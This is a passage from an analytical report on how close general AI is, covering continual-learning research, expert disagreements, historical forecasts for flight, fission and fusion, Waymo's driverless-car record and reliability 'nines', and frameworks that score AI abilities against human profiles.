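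This partly supports the engineering reading, since better training data gave a huge improvement without any new principle. The weights also still held traces of the old facts. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the boost that training had given to the fact's likelihood. But 46% after twenty facts is poor by workplace standards, since a new employee learns more than twenty facts in a morning. A known technique for reducing interference between successive updates raised accuracy on the questions that required using a fact only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to establish an improvement.

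Skills are harder to learn than facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one 8-billion-weight model as it learned to use tools, then answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But in a second experiment, which used changes in Wikipedia over several months, the distillation methods struggled to replace outdated facts, because a method that protects old knowledge also tends to protect old errors. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, coped better with these changes but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

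Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that Google researchers Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented in October 2026. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep it takes no input, moves that information into previously unused weights, and practises on examples it generates. When the model learned unfamiliar languages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones barely fell, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost them. Of these results, this is the closest to what Hassabis has asked for, but it is Google's own and comes from tests, not from months of real work.

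The most widely reported result of the autumn is further from continual learning than it sounds, because the model didn't carry its gains from one session to the next. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports that a 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights, without any training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems it had not seen. The abstract adds that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. But according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), every session started again from the original weights. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. The other three edits raised accuracy by 6.6 points (from 57.2% to 63.8%), 4 points and half a point, and the smallest gain could be chance. The newspaper found no independent replication.

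### The answers for continual learning

Small demonstrations exist for facts and for a short series of languages or tasks, but nobody has shown a general model that learns an unfamiliar job over a long period and keeps its other skills. The answer to the first question is therefore a qualified yes. That is better than Hassabis's remark in January suggested, since he said nobody had worked out how to do it.

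So far, scale alone doesn't seem to cure forgetting, though the evidence on size is messier. When *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on science questions, the larger ones started out better, but all of them lost a substantial amount of earlier ability in order to do well on the new material. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities. Papers also disagree about what earlier work found. *RL's Razor* cites work by Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists what appears to be the same study as finding that they forget more. There is some evidence that size helps, since only the largest of the four models in Liu's family improved itself, while the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves. Most of this work uses models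 far smaller than the leading ones, so it would miss a benefit that appears only at the largest scale.

Specialists name the same gap but disagree about how hard it is to close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, published results fall well short of that prediction. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" with his own algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he has founded a company on that belief.

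The answer to the fourth question is the least encouraging. As researchers make progress on forgetting, they are finding that "continual learning" was several problems, not one missing item. A model can store a fact but fail to use it, or keep its old skills but fail to replace outdated information, and each nightly change to the model raises the certification problem. This doesn't mean the work is going badly, since a vague problem often becomes several definite ones when people start to understand it.

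Together, the answers suggest that general AI still needs a good deal of engineering and at least one method that has yet to work outside small tests. That is somewhat more hopeful than the view that it needs a breakthrough, but when it will arrive remains very uncertain.

### Who thinks what is missing

Sarma and colleagues treat this as the central disagreement in forecasts of general AI. They divide it into two questions: whether existing methods will keep improving as companies scale them up, and whether those improvements would add up to general intelligence. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. People who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so better definitions won't remove the disagreement. Language models drafted most of the survey and people checked and revised it, so its description of the dispute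 is more useful than its verdicts.

Those who think scaling will suffice point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power over several orders of magnitude, and that the same kind of model now handles coding, medicine and mathematics. They also have an answer on continual learning, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out fairly before rejecting. They argue that training is wasteful, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how well a model learns within a session. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model's context window might eventually hold six months of experience.

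Patel has two replies. The first is that labs train models on tasks that thousands of copies can repeat in an identical simulation, such as fixing a program. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election that way, and the result may take years. He thinks this explains why models have been slower to learn ordinary computer use than coding. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but a website won't let a thousand agents try the same checkout. His second reply is that whatever a model learns in one long session disappears unless something moves it into the weights. The first objection is stronger because it applies even if context windows become enormous. A model needs to be good at learning from a few real cases before a long record of them is much use. As Patel says, it is an open question whether training on simulated tasks produces that skill.

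Hassabis thinks one or two ideas are missing. This view fits current systems reasonably well, which are broadly competent but have a gap that many specialists can identify. Its weak point is the number of missing ideas, because continual learning has turned out, on inspection, to be several problems.

LeCun thinks the approach itself is wrong, because models that generate text token by token have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no real capacity to plan, and so can't reach human-level intelligence. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from observation to predict an abstract description of what comes next, without reproducing every detail. His paper with Dupoux and Malik adds a design in which one system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third controls when to use each. Sutton is closer to LeCun than to Hassabis on this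 question, since he says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Part of LeCun's case has held up poorly, since systems built on language models now carry out long tasks that involve a fair amount of planning, however they do it internally. The part about learning from observation and action has held up better, because it concerns the same difficulty reported in the papers on updating weights. LeCun also expects human-level AI sooner than his reputation suggests. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in October 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail. That range overlaps with the five to ten years Hassabis gave in January 2026. Two people who disagree completely about the method can therefore give similar dates, if one of them expects the replacement to come quickly.

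The last group thinks many problems remain: continual learning, planning at several levels at once, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with the unfamiliar, and reliability. If these problems are independent and each has a 70% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving all six is about 12%, compared with 49% for only two. But they probably aren't independent. Language models improved at translation, summarising and answering questions at the same time, although researchers had worked on these separately for decades. Similarly, a good way to learn from few examples might help with most of the list. Someone who counts six problems should therefore say how many different ideas they expect the solutions to need.

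Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at how models perform once a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect these models to score higher on benchmarks, so higher scores would do little to settle the dispute. It would support the scaling view if the models also did well on unfamiliar problems that take many steps, and count against it if they remained brittle on them.

### Flight, fission and fusion

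Both sides cite older technologies. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough can seem decades away even to the people who are about to make it. His main examples were Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

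The Wright quotation is genuine, but it comes from his own memory. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew a powered aircraft in December 1903. Wright was telling the story at his own expense, and Fred Kelly's authorised biography of the brothers gives a thousand years instead of fifty. Both versions sound more like disappointment after a poor season of gliding than a considered forecast.

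Fermi's figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation in early 1939. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would release neutrons when it split and that these might sustain a chain reaction. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. Yudkowsky's paraphrase is fair, but Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nearly four years later rather than three. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years away, but he admitted that he had no citation, so that claim should not count as evidence.

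Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a 10% forecast isn't necessarily bad when the event happens. Fermi also didn't stay at 10% for long. Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris had detected the neutrons. The missing piece was a fact about uranium that a small experiment could reveal, and a very large engineering project followed.

These cases support part of Yudkowsky's argument. A pioneer's feeling that success is far off is weak evidence that it is. But the cases don't show that pioneers usually overestimate how far off success is, because he chose cases where the technology came early.

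Fusion power, by contrast, has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from the fusion reaction his team wanted. The laboratory had to withdraw the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it (3.15 megajoules against 2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than 70 years after Bhabha's speech, no power station runs on fusion.

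| | What an expert expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 50 years, said in 1901 | 2 years |
| Chain reaction | 10% chance, said in 1939 | nearly 4 years |
| Fusion power | 20 years, said in 1955 | not yet, after 71 years |

The four questions would have given mixed results on these cases. When Wilbur lost heart, the Wrights already had gliders that carried a person, so a small demonstration existed. In early 1939 nobody had one for the chain reaction, and anyone relying on the questions would have been too pessimistic. Most people would have classed fusion as engineering, because physicists knew the principle and had released the energy in a bomb in 1952, but a gap classed as engineering can still take a long time to close. The fourth question would have given the best warning of this, because each new machine showed the hot gas escaping in ways its designers had not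 expected.

Three famous cases can't show how often experts' forecasts are too early or too late, but they justify widening a forecast of two to three years in both directions when the technology still has an unsolved problem.

### Whether AI can find the missing idea

Unlike the Wrights or Fermi, AI researchers can use the technology they are developing to help them. If models can do AI research, researchers might find a missing idea much sooner than they would on their own. Business Standard gave no figures when it reported Kavukcuoglu's claim that Google's models help develop their successors, but his rivals have given some. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated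 research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

These are large changes if the figures are even roughly right. But the figures measure how much work the systems do, and Sarma and colleagues warn that faster inputs to research don't guarantee faster results, since the extra work may only keep progress at its current pace. People also judge their own speed-up poorly. The survey cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to want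 outside measurements.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing the ability that matters here. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are little evidence, stronger models have come out since, and researchers may be hard to please about a question they have answered in their own way. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of its system, in which people choose the problem and the machine does the work.

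Experiments on editing weights show a similar division of labour. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a known fault in a small language model by changing its weights directly. According to The Rio Times, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Few human specialists could do this by looking at the weights. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who had no part in the work, thinks Astra could probably do it only because its training included similar experiments by people. If so, it is a remarkable application of known methods. The model it repaired was also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

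Some critics go further and argue that current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them, because this takes a conceptual leap they can't reliably make. The evidence doesn't establish this, since it covers few attempts and human researchers rarely make such leaps either. An AI system could also shorten the wait without producing the idea alone. If researchers have a hundred candidate methods for continual learning and can afford to test ten a year, a system that runs the experiments at a fifth of the cost cuts the search from ten years to two, provided that one of the hundred works.

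If none of the proposed ideas works, faster testing only reveals that sooner. And if half of the ten years is spent waiting for slow trials, such as watching a model do a job for months, the same speed-up cuts the total only to six years. The gain therefore depends on whether the gap is unfinished engineering or a missing discovery. AI shortens engineering fairly dependably, and it shortens the search for a discovery when the answer is among ideas that people or the models already know how to propose.

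## Checking the method on driverless cars

We can compare a readiness rating for driverless cars with what happened, which we can't yet do for continual learning. The main parts of a driverless car worked in the 1990s, experienced people said the complete car was close, and passengers in some cities now pay to ride in one.

### From a minivan to a taxi service

*AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University*, a summary of the university's first ten years of work on automated driving, describes vehicles that drove at up to 55 miles per hour, by day and by night. They went more than 90 miles on public roads without human intervention, avoided obstacles and parked themselves. According to Roos's History.com timeline, a car drove itself more than 1,050 miles from Germany to Denmark in the mid-1990s.

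In July 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, took a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that a computer steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%. It used video to find the centre of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and the car ahead. The researchers had to steer on newly paved roads without markings, and when low sun or shadows interfered with the program. According to the university's *No Hands Across America!*, they also worked the throttle and brake for the whole trip, so the 98% covers only steering.

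In 2015 a car fitted out by the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. By that measure, 20 years of work had gained about one percentage point. The percentage doesn't show most of the progress or how much work was left, since a car that needs a driver for 1% of the trip still can't make the trip without one.

Between those two trips, the US defence research agency DARPA held three races. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best one covered just over seven. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished the 60-mile course, and Carnegie Mellon's car won.

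Google started its own project in 2009. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought at the time that the product was very close. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

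Waymo had expanded to 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Later that month it had 15 cities and more than 4,000 cars, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, according to the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

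Karpathy's 2025 description of such deployments as "pretty minimal" is now somewhat out of date. Waymo's safety figures for five metropolitan areas cover about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, though, those cars drive only about one in every 15,000 of the more than 3 trillion miles driven in the US each year.

### The safety record

| | Waymo's own analysis | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) |
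|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring because IIHS, an insurer-funded research body, built its own comparison. It examined 736 crash reports on automated vehicles from several companies and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. But the study isn't wholly independent, because IIHS relied on mileage data Waymo volunteered. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

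The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Even if bad luck had raised the actual number to nine, the reduction would still be 84%, so the cars are very probably much safer than the average driver on the same streets. That average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so the cars' advantage over a careful, sober driver would be smaller.

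Deaths are too rare to settle whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars' death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without any death, and Waymo's cars have already been in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com. The motorcyclist caused the first collision, but Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault.

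### What people predicted

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | ordinary people would use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service in one metropolitan area in 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
| Ford, August 2016 | a car without a steering wheel, in commercial ride services by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
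| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise missed the date, and GM stopped funding the taxis in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

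These predictions are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use the table to estimate what share of all such predictions fail. Pomerleau, who had made the 1995 trip, did better. He recalled in 2015 that his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or by 2015 at the latest, and he now expected commercial vehicles in another five or ten. The first forecast was at least five years too early. The second came true at the early end of its range, if a service in and around Phoenix counts. What Brin predicted arrived three years late if one city is enough, and later still if "ordinary people" means people in most places.

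### What took the time

Handling rare situations took much of the time. The 1995 minivan lost its way on fresh asphalt at roadworks, and roadworks were still causing trouble in May 2026, when Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it fixed how its cars handled construction sites. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July, and access was restored gradually. The pause lasted more than two months, even though no Waymo car had crashed at a freeway construction site in Phoenix.

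Detailed road maps solved part of the problem but created other work. They guided the cars of 2015 but did not exist in 1995, when the minivan used satellite positioning only to measure its speed. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's safety data come from roads the company has already mapped, so we can't infer from good results there how the cars would do on unmapped roads.

Waymo also keeps remote staff on standby. They helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the quarter before. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that people were more involved than passengers realised, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. The figures partly support his suspicion. Help once every 206 miles is far too infrequent for people to be doing the driving, but without it cars would have been stranded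 about 1,760 times a day.

He also thought Waymo had few cars because the service didn't yet pay for itself. The fleet has since grown, but 47.9% of the miles it drove in California in the third quarter were without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo may be using cars to prepare for new areas.

A lack of legal rules clearly delayed at least one system. In 2017 Audi presented a system that could take over driving in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but the company struggled to sell it because no legal framework covered such cars. A United Nations forum adopted international rules in 2020, and Honda got approval in Japan for a similar system that November. The law explains less of Waymo's delay, because Arizona explicitly allowed cars without drivers in 2018 and Waymo didn't open its service to everyone until 2020.

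### Counting in nines

Karpathy calls this a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second and 99.9% a third, and each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Suppose a taxi company gives 51,000 rides a day, as Waymo did in California in September, and we count a ride as a failure if it ends in a crash.

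| Rides without a crash | Crashes a day | Crash-free rides needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 510 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 51 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 5 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | one every two days | 300,000 |

At Tesla's pace, going from 99% to 99.999% would take 5 to 7.5 years and raise the success rate by less than one percentage point. A developer at 99% has two of the five nines it needs, but it would think the job was almost finished if it judged by the success rate.

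Human drivers complete roughly five nines of rides (99.999%) without a crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles and Waymo had 1.28. The average passenger ride in California is 4.25 miles, so a human driver would crash about once in 58,000 such rides (99.998% without a crash) and a Waymo car about once in 184,000 (99.9995%). But Waymo's cars need remote help about once in 48 rides of that length, so under two nines of rides (99%) are completed without it. Waymo got driverless taxis onto the road before they were fully independent by making them good at stopping safely and asking for help.

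Karpathy's rule is one engineer's rule of thumb, and he wasn't sure of his count. It also covers only the work of fixing failures. The last column of the table shows that each nine takes ten times as much testing to prove as the one before, and failures to learn from become ten times rarer. A company can keep a steady pace only if its fleet or simulations grow fast enough to compensate.

### What the readiness chart showed

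Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also rated self-driving cars in their 2022 report. They put driver assistance at TRL 9, driverless cars limited to set places and conditions at TRL 4–7 (mostly 5), and driverless cars that can go anywhere at TRL 2–4. The gap between the two driverless categories is smaller than most people would expect.

The middle rating, for driving in set places, looks too low. The report says that no commercial system of that kind existed because the law didn't support one, but it also describes Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix as one of the field's greatest achievements. Rating the best company, as the report's own method requires, would have put driving in set places at 8 or 9, four to seven levels above driving anywhere. In late 2026 the rating for set places is clearly 9.

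A steep drop on these charts usually means that the broad version needs new research, but that is doubtful for driverless cars. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call "driving anywhere" ill-defined, because it differs from the level below only in how many places and conditions it includes. They note that the same lane-keeping system might need no supervision on a well-lit highway, a backup driver at night, and constant supervision in snow. A company can therefore work towards the top level one city and one kind of weather at a time, and Waymo's growth since 2020 suggests that this works, at least in American cities.

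### An assessor in 2007

By November 2007, just after the race in the mock town, steering, obstacle avoidance, parking and route planning had all worked outdoors in full-size vehicles. Someone judging the technology by these parts alone could easily have concluded that a product was a few years away. Brin said much the same five years later.

Rating the connections would hardly have changed that conclusion, because six vehicles had just used all these abilities together for 60 miles. The questions that separate engineering from discovery would have suggested that the remaining work was engineering, which was mostly right. The exception was recognising what is on the road. Trained neural networks now do much of this, and they became good enough for it only after about 2012.

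Checking reliability would have warned people that driverless cars were still years away. The six finishers had driven a total of 360 miles, in a town without pedestrians. Human drivers go about 250,000 miles between police-reportable crashes. If we generously assume the cars made one serious error per 100 miles, they would have completed about 96% of average taxi rides and needed roughly 3.4 more nines of reliability to match people. At Tesla's later rate of improvement, that would take six to eight and a half years, so the cars would have matched people between 2013 and 2016.

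Even that is four to seven years too early for a service in one metropolitan area, and it uses a pace that nobody knew in 2007. So the full method would have been more accurate than a list of working parts, but still too optimistic. The assessor could have guessed that proof, permission and cost would add years, but had no good way to estimate how many.

### How far the comparison with general AI goes

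The gap between demonstration and product also appears in other fields where a mistake can do serious harm. Karpathy expects it in software that many people depend on, where one error can expose the personal data of millions, but not in casual programming. Faster systems need a lower error rate per unit of work. Patel estimates that human drivers make about one mistake every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate that worked 100 times as fast as a person would make one about every 26 days.

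Waymo could sell rides long before its cars could drive everywhere, because it chose which streets they drove on. AI companies can likewise sell products for particular jobs, but a system that works only on chosen jobs isn't general. The driverless equivalent of general AI is a car that can drive anywhere, and Waymo hasn't built one after 17 years of work.

Other differences favour a faster arrival for general AI. Every additional taxi requires a car, while another copy of a model needs only time on a chip, and Karpathy agrees that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. Many AI errors also do little harm. Someone who gets a bad paragraph can ask for another, so companies can sell models that are less reliable than a driverless taxi must be, and learn from millions of users while improving the models.

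Patel objected that developers of driverless cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which large models already have to a useful degree. Moving such a model into a new field might then be like taking a working driverless taxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's history fits the claim that later cities go faster, since its first city took 11 years and the next 14 together took about six. Karpathy replied that the models still have many gaps and don't generalise automatically. If he is right, some fields will be more like Waymo's first city than its later ones. The need for continual learning is a likely reason, because a job that changes every month keeps producing new situations.

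## Comparing current systems with people

We can compare driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile. General AI has no single measure like that, so researchers have tried dividing human intelligence into separate abilities and scoring a system on each. They have also looked for tasks that people find easy and machines can't do. As long as such tasks are easy to find, the machine is probably missing something that people have.

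### Scoring a profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching a well-educated adult and lists tests for this in ten domains. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of data on which test results go together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as general AI.

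| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | say whether two series of notes are the same | 2 | 4 |
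| Long-term memory storage | recall a film the user showed it last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy text, react to a signal, use a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5 writes faster than any person, but reading, writing and arithmetic are only three of the ten speed tests, and it was slow at the others or couldn't do them.

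A score of 100 describes someone who has mastered every domain, which most people with a degree have not done, so GPT-5's total does not mean it is 57% of a person. If graduates would average 85, for example, GPT-5 was closer to them than its total suggests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's paper of March 2026, criticises earlier efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

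The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it doesn't describe the state of AI in late 2026. Newer models are clearly better at several of the tested abilities, but if they still can't store memories, they can score at most 90%.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports somewhat newer measurements on eight dimensions. The two Gemini 3 models did best overall, but the systems had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, choosing means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight), which babies acquire before they can talk.

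Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and again by how they behaved on matching tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Attitudes are probably harder to test than arithmetic, but a good score on a human memory test still doesn't guarantee that a model will remember what it needs to at work.

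### DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists ten items, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware. The paper recommends measuring it separately.

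In this method, evaluators first test a system on many tasks that its developers haven't seen. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The framework is still a plan. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Hassabis lists learning among the things that are missing, so the framework can't yet settle the part of his claim that matters most.

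Comparing systems with people gives a better idea of what "human level" could mean. One profile in the paper is a system above the human median on all ten faculties, a standard few people would meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven. A machine could therefore score below the median on at least one faculty and still have a profile common among people. However, people rarely score near zero on one faculty and near the maximum on several others.

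The two frameworks also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the ability itself. They call it a "capability contortion" when a developer uses a huge context window in place of long-term memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall. DeepMind's researchers look only at what the system can do, and would test it with its built-in tools. They admit this causes problems, since a system that can search the internet during a history test isn't showing that it remembers history. An assistant that keeps good notes might therefore do well on memory under DeepMind's rules but score zero for memory storage under those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

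### Why the summary rule matters

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth averages 90%, but its overall score is 0% if the weakest domain sets it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, but they warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% in memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts both rules into one formula:

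$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. With $p = -1$, it gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it approaches the lowest score.

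| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten domains at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, from Fourati | 58% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

He thinks the weakest-domain rule is too coarse, because the result changes only when the lowest score does. His own measure, which averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

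These figures are less reliable than they look. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-5 should get 0%, not 16%. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%, though no grader could tell a memory score of 0% from one of 1%. He also supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That comparison is less convincing now that the best model scores 95.8% on those puzzles, because nobody has shown that its abilities are anything like that complete.

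Whether a strength can compensate for a weakness depends on which ability is weak. A deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing and so, by the weakest-domain rule, have no general intelligence, which is absurd. DeepMind's paper allows for this, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Memory storage is different because so much else relies on it. A person who can't retain anything from last week can't learn a trade, however well they reason.

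The length of the job matters too. Notes and a long context window may be a good substitute for memory during an afternoon's work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and the weak results for note-taking agents on *Continual Learning Bench* are consistent with this.

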